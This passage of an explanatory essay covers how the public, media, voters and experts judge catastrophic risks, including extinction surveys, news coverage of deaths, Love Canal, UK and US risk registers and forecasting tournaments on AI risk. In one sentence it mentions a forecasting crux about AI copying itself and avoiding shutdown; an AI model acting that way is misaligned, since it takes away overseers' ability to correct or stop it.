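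People might also fail to prioritise preventing extinction because they don't think it is much worse than a smaller catastrophe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

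Other groups saw versions that changed the victims, the type of harm or the information about the future. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
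| Survivors' descendants have a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% |

The first two changes were meant to make people think less about immediate suffering. Both raised the share of people in Britain who found extinction uniquely bad, although the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance. The reminder had a larger effect, which suggests that many people had not been thinking about future generations. But half of the British respondents and most of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after reading it, so forgetting about the future is only part of the explanation.

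Those people were not necessarily making a mistake. In a population of 8 billion, killing 80% would mean 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 1.6 billion. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive should therefore see a greater difference between nobody dying and 80% dying than between 80% and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 agreed with him even without a reminder. Psychology can explain why fewer other people agree, but it can't show which view is right.

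People do think extinction matters. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median respondent thought 11% of global income, or more than $10 trillion a year, should go to reducing it. But when people in another survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

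Underestimating the probability doesn't seem to explain that low rank. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the wording of such questions can change the answers enormously. The Americans in the first survey said the risk would have to reach 30% before it deserved to be the top priority, and 71% of them set that threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

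Coleman and colleagues gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a probability by a loss, with practice problems and feedback. The training had no effect on how people prioritised extinction against other issues, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Thinking more carefully about probability may therefore make people less alarmed without making them more willing to act.

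Making people more sensitive to scale didn't change their priorities either. The group that first considered the city of a million set a lower threshold for making extinction the top priority, but when asked to divide limited resources, it favoured preventing extinction about as much as the control group did. Both groups leaned slightly towards preventing extinction over issues such as health care and education, while both groups in the training experiment leaned the other way on the same measure. These opposite results make it hard to say how Americans would rank extinction in general, but both experiments suggest that people don't set priorities by calculating expected loss.

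### Which causes fit Ebola, and which fit AI?

Availability fits the 2014 Ebola polls well. The share of Americans who called the disease a major threat doubled after the diagnosis in Dallas, and fewer people were worried in 2026, when nobody had caught the virus in the United States. Ebola was deadly and frightening in both years, so dread alone can't explain the difference, though it could explain why so many people were worried in the first place. But the Dallas case gave people new information as well as a vivid example, so some increase in worry would have been reasonable even without bias.

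Most Americans were worried about AI in September 2026, although no AI disaster had killed large numbers of people. That doesn't fit the argument in Arithmetic of Compassion that we neglect existential risks because we have no emotional memories of them. Most people who fear nuclear war have no memory of Hiroshima either, so it seems people can fear a disaster without having lived through one.

Availability could still play a part if it includes things that are easy to imagine. People have seen machines attack humans in films, and in the summer of 2026 they read about AI agents attacking real computer systems. In the British surveys, fewer people named AI when they had to think of causes of extinction themselves than chose it from a list. If researchers repeated the free-text survey and many more people named AI, the result would show that AI now comes to mind more readily, but not why.

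Dread and unfamiliarity are also plausible causes. AI is new, few people understand how it works, and the disasters experts describe involve a loss of control that most people would never have agreed to risk. AI would probably score high on both of Slovic's factors, as nuclear power did. But they can't easily explain why worry rose so much among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly at all among conservatives, since AI was equally new to both. News and politics can make a hazard seem more or less alarming to different groups. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to describe this process in *The Social Amplification of Risk*.

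General feelings about AI may also affect how risky people think it is. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large experiments on the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a technology by whether we like it. The results supported an earlier finding that learning a technology is riskier makes people think it is less beneficial, and learning of greater benefits makes them think it is less risky. If the same is true of AI, someone who dislikes it because it threatens her job may also think it is more likely to destroy humanity. Experts who expect large benefits may underestimate the danger for the same reason.

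People may also be worried because the leaders of AI companies have warned them about extinction. Taking such a warning seriously doesn't require a bias, although people might still give it more weight because it is vivid.

Most of these explanations remain untested for AI. Schubert and colleagues didn't specify what caused the catastrophes in their scenarios. Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample to rank possible causes of extinction by likelihood, but asked how bad extinction would be and how much priority it deserves without specifying a cause. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a planned study as the first systematic one of public reactions to global catastrophes, including those caused by AI, which suggests that there has been little research.

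An experiment could separate some of the causes. Researchers could give one group a vivid story about an AI disaster, another an expert's estimate of its probability, a third an account of AI's medical benefits, and a fourth nothing to read. They could then ask everyone how worried they are about AI and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. If reading about the medical benefits lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction, the affect heuristic would be a likely cause. If the story raised people's worry but not their estimates, probability neglect would be more plausible.

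## How do news coverage and politics shape what governments prepare for?

Most people learn about disasters from the news, which covers some causes of death far more than others. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025), by Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues, compared what killed Americans in 2023 with what the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website covered that year.

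Researchers chose the 12 leading causes of death and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of coverage. Together, the 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths. The researchers used Media Cloud, a news analysis platform, to count the articles that mentioned each cause, then compared each cause's share of mentions with its share of deaths.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

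### What "18,000 times" means

Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, or about 0.0007% of the 2.35 million deaths in the comparison. A ratio of 18,000 therefore implies that terrorism got about 12% of the newspaper's mentions. That 12% is a useful measure of editors' choices, but the 18,000 depends heavily on the 16. If coverage had stayed the same, other death tolls would have given very different ratios:

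| Deaths from terrorism | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|
| 8 | 36,000 times |
| 16 (2023) | 18,000 times |
| 70 (yearly average, 1975–2025) | 4,100 times |
| 2,979 (the 9/11 attacks) | 97 times |

The ratio would be infinite if there were no deaths. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 4,000 for the same study, without explaining the difference. Some of the articles were probably about terrorism abroad, such as Hamas's attack on Israel that October, but the 16 deaths were all in the United States.

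Current deaths are also a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. In January 2020, Covid-19 had killed hardly any Americans, so a newspaper that matched its coverage to deaths would have ignored it. Expected deaths would be a better guide. Covid-19 eventually killed about 1.2 million Americans, and Metabiota puts the yearly risk of another pandemic at least as deadly at 2.5% to 3.3%. That implies at least 30,000 to 40,000 expected American deaths a year, more than from homicide. Even the lowest estimate, 0.6%, implies about 7,000. By this measure, newspapers should cover pandemics regularly, even in years when nobody dies in one.

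Ritchie and her colleagues don't think news coverage should match deaths exactly. Heart disease kills almost 2,000 Americans every day, so another 2,000 deaths are not news, and a newspaper that reported little else would soon lose its readers. But they warn that people can easily mistake how often they read about a danger for how common it is.

### Does coverage cause fear?

The best-known evidence linking news coverage to fear is a correlation. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 33% of people who often followed local crime news were extremely or very concerned that crime would affect them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. This doesn't show that crime news causes worry, because people in dangerous neighbourhoods have more reason both to worry and to read about crime, and anxious people may look for crime news wherever they live.

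Earlier research found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny part of changes in news coverage. Public fear could also drive coverage, because frightened readers click on frightening stories. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen over the previous year, although it fell a lot over the whole period. News coverage could plausibly explain that mistake, but the surveys can't prove it.

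To separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the danger itself, researchers need cases where coverage changes for unrelated reasons. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. They found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how deadly a disaster is, so the most likely explanation is that they displaced news coverage of it.

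This is good evidence that coverage affects what governments do, but weaker evidence that it frightens the public, because officials read newspapers too and may have acted without pressure from voters.

### How a scare becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how public alarm can reinforce itself. In an availability cascade, people hear others call something dangerous, find the claim more believable because they hear it often, and repeat it. Some people join in because they think the others know more. Others doubt the claim but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous.

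The first of these motives can mislead even careful people. Suppose a waste dump is harmless, but the neighbours start out thinking it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has private evidence with a 70% chance of being right, and they give their opinions in turn. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both misled and call the dump dangerous. If the third neighbour's evidence suggests that it is safe, she still has two pieces of evidence against her one, so she sensibly agrees with the first two. The fourth is in the same position, because he learns nothing new from the third neighbour's opinion. A thousand people could end up calling the dump dangerous because of two people's evidence.

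Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company had dumped about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an old canal there, covered it with soil and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The cascade began when the canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Local newspapers then reported residents' fears of burns, nausea and undrinkable water. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests, and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

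In 1978, residents of Love Canal, New York, shouted at the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, that he was killing their children. By 1979, Kuran and Sunstein write, anyone who questioned the alarming studies of the area risked being accused of joining a cover-up. The state and federal governments paid to move hundreds of families. In 1980, when polls showed that 80% of Americans wanted prompt action on abandoned waste sites, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion.

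Kuran and Sunstein thought it unproven that Love Canal had ever posed a significant risk to anyone, but later evidence suggests that the fear had some basis. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, used state records to trace 1,799 births to 980 women who had lived in the area. Babies born there before the families moved away were more likely to be premature than babies in the rest of the state. Earlier tests of stored blood samples had also found higher levels of two chemicals in people who lived closest to the canal. Other differences between the women may explain some of the premature births.

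The priorities may still have been wrong. Tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than the cost of Superfund. They also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and cite the struggle for black civil rights as an example. Cascades can spread warnings about both real and imaginary dangers, so evidence that fear of AI spread through one would not show that the danger is small.

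Another objection is that people's values explain their fears better than mental shortcuts do. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people judge risks in line with their cultural outlook. Sunstein replies in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural differences come largely from social influence and the limits of human reasoning. The rise in worry about AI among liberals but not conservatives fits both accounts, because a cascade can stay within one political group.

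### What voters reward

Elections give politicians a reason to spend money after a disaster rather than before it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there on disaster relief or preparedness in the previous three years. They studied more than 3,000 counties across the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and controlled for national trends and lasting differences between counties.

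Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the share of the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

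Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. They found that 1% more spending on it over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, which gives

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle.

Flood defences last longer than four years, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, which reduces the value of the benefit to about 68% of its previous level with each cycle. They applied the reduction to the first cycle too, so the total is

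$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …), or about $15.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.105% alone implies a total anywhere from about $3 to $27 for each dollar, though even $3 would be an excellent return. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project may be less useful if governments do the most urgent ones first. The study covered natural hazards such as floods, storms and earthquakes, so we can't use it to estimate the return on preparing for pandemics or AI disasters.

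Voters may have ignored preparedness spending more because it didn't pay them directly than because they are short-sighted. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief spent on public needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra couldn't properly test whether voters would reward preparedness grants to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to such grants. They also had no measure of news coverage, although they cite earlier research showing that politicians in India respond more strongly to crises where the media are more active.

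Other research suggests that voters are more far-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that politicians underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right. People may support flood defences when a researcher asks about them but not know which politician paid for the ones near their home. If so, politicians could win votes by making preparedness more visible.

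Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as an area where the government did invest heavily in prevention. One difference from flood defences is that passengers see airport security whenever they fly, so the growth in counterterrorism spending after 9/11 doesn't contradict their theory.

A disaster can make other kinds of preparedness popular too, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. Counting two priorities per person in 2006 but only one in 2008 exaggerates the drop, but can't plausibly explain all of it.

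### How Britain scores its risks

Official risk assessments are supposed to keep governments from simply following the news. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026) is the public version of a longer internal assessment. It lists 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, and officials score each for likelihood and impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |
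| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |

Officials assess likelihood over five years, or two for malicious threats. To score impact, they consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic losses and damage to essential services, and base the score on the most severe.

They score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic this is still very severe. Half the population falls ill, and in the 2023 edition the Cabinet Office assumed that 2.5% of those people would die. With a population of about 67 million, that is

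67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 840,000 deaths,

more than three times Britain's toll from Covid-19.

Leaving out extreme outcomes can still hide most of the danger from a heavy-tailed threat. Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected deaths are 500 from the first outcome and 10,000 from the second. Officials who ignored the second outcome as too unlikely would plan for less than a twentieth of the total. The impact scale has a similar weakness because its top score has no upper limit. A national power cut and a pandemic both count as catastrophic, although the pandemic could kill far more people.

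Officials can also be wrong about which scenarios are reasonable. In the 2017 register, they expected an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza to kill up to 100 people in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks since the register's first edition in 2008, but the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

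The 2026 register treats pandemics, nuclear risks and AI very differently. It rates a pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%, or about 1% to 5.6% a year. *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* (Walters, 2023), a GB News report on the 2023 edition, gave readers only the top of that range. A journalist could have reported a 5% chance from the same band.

The main nuclear entry in the public register is a miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes one country launching a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. Officials rate the impact as significant and the likelihood as 1–5%. The register leaves out some highly sensitive risks, so we can't infer that officials see little danger of a nuclear attack on Britain itself.

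AI has no score of its own. Officials treat it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does harm, and assess it separately in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. They also consider how AI could worsen the scored risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. This approach suits gradual harms such as job losses better than a sudden loss of control over AI, which the guide to the 2026 register doesn't mention.

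Even if officials scored the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, using a five-year period would make it look unlikely. Superforecasters' 2022 estimate for 2030 would fall in the register's lowest band, and their estimate for 2100 would fall two bands higher.

### American and international rankings

In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The law explicitly covers severe pandemics, and the website PolicyRisk argues that it gives the government a legal basis for preparing for them when there is no outbreak.

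RAND, a research organisation, published the resulting assessment in 2024. It covers six threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, AI, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. The researchers considered deaths as well as effects on governments, economies, ecosystems and society, and examined how each risk might change in the coming decade. They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. They treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by giving people information they need to build a weapon.

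The law did not bring funding to match. Within months of RAND's assessment, the health department was cancelling pandemic-era grants. The same comparison is difficult for Britain because the guide to the register gives no spending figures for any risk.

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, bases its risk ranking on a survey of more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations. They rate how severe 33 risks would be over two years and over ten. These ratings are not probabilities, and the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) states that it does not offer predictions.

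The two-year ranking seems to follow current events. After a year of trade disputes, conflict between countries through tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons rose eight places to first. According to *Turbulence ahead*, fears of an economic downturn and of inflation both rose eight places. The ten-year ranking is very different. Atelier Horizons lists the top five risks as extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, misinformation, and harmful effects of AI.

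Pandemics and nuclear war are missing from that top five, although British officials and RAND take both seriously. This may be partly because respondents rate severity on a short scale, which makes it hard to distinguish a bad outcome from the death of millions. Organisations also choose different threats to cover. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, but pandemics aren't one of them, and its AI chapter is about military decisions. A threat's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that experts think it unimportant.

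The Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. A government that faces voters within two years has little electoral reason to prepare for a danger that most people expect later, especially if voters reward disaster relief more than prevention.

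## Should expert estimates override public judgement?

A government preparing for a disaster that few voters are thinking about has to rely on specialists' estimates of how likely it is. Specialists' judgement should override the public's on factual questions where specialists regularly find out whether they were right. Their forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes have much weaker support, and their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide which risks people should have to accept.

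### Are experts better at judging risk?

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judged risk more accurately than the public, or even differently, although most researchers assumed that experts were more accurate.

Most of the studies comparing experts with the public didn't measure accuracy. Toxicologists gave chemicals lower risk ratings than the public did, for example, but a lower rating is only more accurate if the risk is low. The groups also differed in more than expertise. Age, sex, education and income all correlate with how people judge risk, so a study that compares well-paid male engineers with a cross-section of the public may partly be measuring those differences.

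The best-known evidence for experts' accuracy was Slovic's comparison of 15 risk specialists with members of the League of Women Voters and other groups. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give several reasons to doubt this evidence. The researchers asked for ratings of "risk" without saying clearly that they would compare the answers with death rates, so lay people may have considered whether a risk was voluntary or controllable while the specialists thought only about deaths. The 15 specialists were also unlikely to be experts on hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

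In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (2002), Wright, Bolger and Rowe tried to run a fairer comparison. They asked life insurance underwriters and university students how likely people were to die from various conditions, and how likely someone with each condition was to die from it. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, but overestimated the probabilities and underestimated how much deadlier some conditions were than others. The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly.

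Underwriters may have learned little from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. An applicant might die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after the underwriter has forgotten the case. Trainees learn to match their seniors' judgements instead, which can pass on the seniors' mistakes.

Weather forecasters, by contrast, make forecasts every day and soon see the results. They are well calibrated, meaning it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. But feedback only helps people who pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur.

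Specialists in large disasters get good feedback on some questions and almost none on others. Doctors have seen how Ebola spreads in many outbreaks, so they have good grounds for correcting someone who thinks mosquitoes carry it, but they have seen far fewer pandemics. In the early 1990s, British politicians used selected expert predictions to reassure people about eating beef from herds with "mad cow disease", but experts predicted the resulting human deaths poorly.

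Breaking a forecast into steps, as Hellman did for nuclear war and Carlsmith did for AI, doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Wright and colleagues found in earlier experiments that probabilities calculated from separate steps were no better calibrated than direct guesses. Errors can also compound when the steps are multiplied together. If a forecaster overestimates each of four probabilities by a fifth, the result is about 2.1 times the correct value (1.2⁴).

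None of this shows that experts and the public are equally accurate about catastrophes, and nine studies with weak designs can't establish it either. The 2022 tournament allows a better test, because its organisers have since compared some of the forecasts with what happened.

### Who was right about the near future?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

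| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as high a probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more about the pace of AI. The results all reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly, so the weight of the evidence is much closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1, than to the product of the four ratios. That product, about 65 to 1, would be the right figure if the results were independent.

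Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

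The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate for climate technology, where it was slow. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they are generally optimistic about the technologies they study, though two fields are too few to be sure.

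The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the educated public's average score would rank at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. This is good evidence for preferring either group's estimates to the public's on short-range factual questions.

But the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For the same reason, short-range scores are a poor test of judgement about catastrophes, because someone who always puts the chance of a catastrophe at zero will have a perfect record until one happens.

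Among the tournament's participants, the institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. Neither pessimists nor optimists can therefore cite these results as proof of better judgement. In the public sample, people with more accurate short-range forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk, but they were still much less accurate as a group than the tournament's participants.

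### Why a good record may not carry over

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject. Forecasters improve when they learn quickly from their mistakes, but feedback about existential risk comes very slowly, and it is hard to find short-term events that predict long-term outcomes.

Low probabilities make forecasts even harder to check. Suppose we could watch 100 independent threats, each as likely as extinction from AI by 2100. The chance that none of them happened would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the AI experts' estimate of 3% were right, and 0.9962¹⁰⁰, or about 68%, if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were right. We could learn a good deal about which group was right from 100 cases, but there can be only one case of human extinction, and nobody would be alive afterwards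 to check the forecasts.

Skill at short-range forecasting might still carry over to long-range questions, but there is little evidence either way. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats this as an open problem and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would at least show which kinds of forecasters best predict AI progress.

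Superforecasters built their records mainly on political and economic questions, where it is usually right to assume that the world will change slowly. That habit probably made their AI forecasts less accurate, and it may also have lowered their estimates of AI risk. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, so expecting slower progress explains only part of the gap.

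AI researchers have a different limitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, acknowledges that they have no known skill at forecasting in general, but argues that they are still among the best-placed people to make informed guesses because they know the technology and have watched it develop. That is reasonable for questions about what AI will be able to do. But whether AI kills a large part of humanity also depends on weapons, governments and how people respond to early accidents, and a researcher who trains language models may know no more about those than a well-read superforecaster.

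### Who volunteers, and how far they disagree

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The specialist samples were also small, with about 30 people in AI and about a dozen in nuclear risk.

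A modest difference in willingness to take part can completely change a median. Suppose that 30% of the specialists in a field put some risk at 10%, and the other 70% put it at 0.5%. The field's median is 0.5%. If the worried specialists are four times as likely to join a study, their share of the participants is

(0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) ≈ 63%,

and the study reports a median of 10%.

Nobody knows how large this effect was in the tournament. One commentator pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been especially interested in the subject or open to unusual ideas. But attending a meetup doesn't show that someone is biased, because some people probably joined the movement after studying AI and concluding that it was dangerous.

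Selection is much stronger in surveys of people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers warned that people who have chosen this work probably already believe the risk is serious. The survey is useful for finding out what leaders in the field think, but reporting the 25% as the view of "AI experts" would mislead readers, since the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed was 5% for a similar outcome.

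Medians also hide large disagreements within each study. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) pooled the individual forecasts of experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the 5th percentile was about 1 in a million and the 95th was 37%. These percentiles exclude seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them by superforecasters, because nobody can be completely certain that extinction won't happen.

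The answers are so far apart that the choice of average matters too. The geometric mean of the forecasts for AI was about 0.005% a year, and the ordinary mean was 0.12%, more than 20 times as high. Both are valid, but a few very high estimates can greatly raise the ordinary mean, while very low ones pull down the geometric mean. A government that receives a single figure from an expert panel should ask how the panel calculated it and how widely the answers varied.

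### What eight weeks of argument changed

Neither side changed its views much in the tournament, where participants had to discuss dozens of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants.

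Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
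|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

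The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her estimates are consistent, because

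0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The event would change her mind a lot, but she thinks it probably won't happen. A good crux needs a large effect and a reasonable chance of going either way. One of the best cruxes they found was whether an independent evaluator would show before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of participants, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

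Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began by observing that humans, as a more intelligent species, had driven many other large mammals to extinction. Both observations are true, but we cannot tell from either how closely AI will resemble the past cases.

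Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the 2022 tournament may have kept their existing views because they looked for evidence that supported them, especially on distant questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

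An official who can't tell which group is right should not simply choose one. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics' 0.12% is the better estimate and a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% is, her own estimate should be

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

That is about 18 times the sceptics' figure, even though she mostly agrees with them. A group could gain influence under this method by exaggerating, so she needs a reason for the 10%, such as the quality of the group's arguments or its record on related questions. She should give less weight to a group whose members joined because they were already alarmed.

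The two groups differed less about policy than their forecasts would lead you to expect. Some sceptics considered a 1% risk of catastrophe very high, and one thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of a disaster that killed 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. In such cases a government can act without knowing which forecast is right.

### Do experts and the public want the same things?

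Better forecasts can't settle every dispute about risk, because people also disagree about what the government should protect. Cass Sunstein, Paul Slovic and Dan Kahan have argued for two decades about how much of the public's fear is a mistake and how much reflects values that deserve respect.

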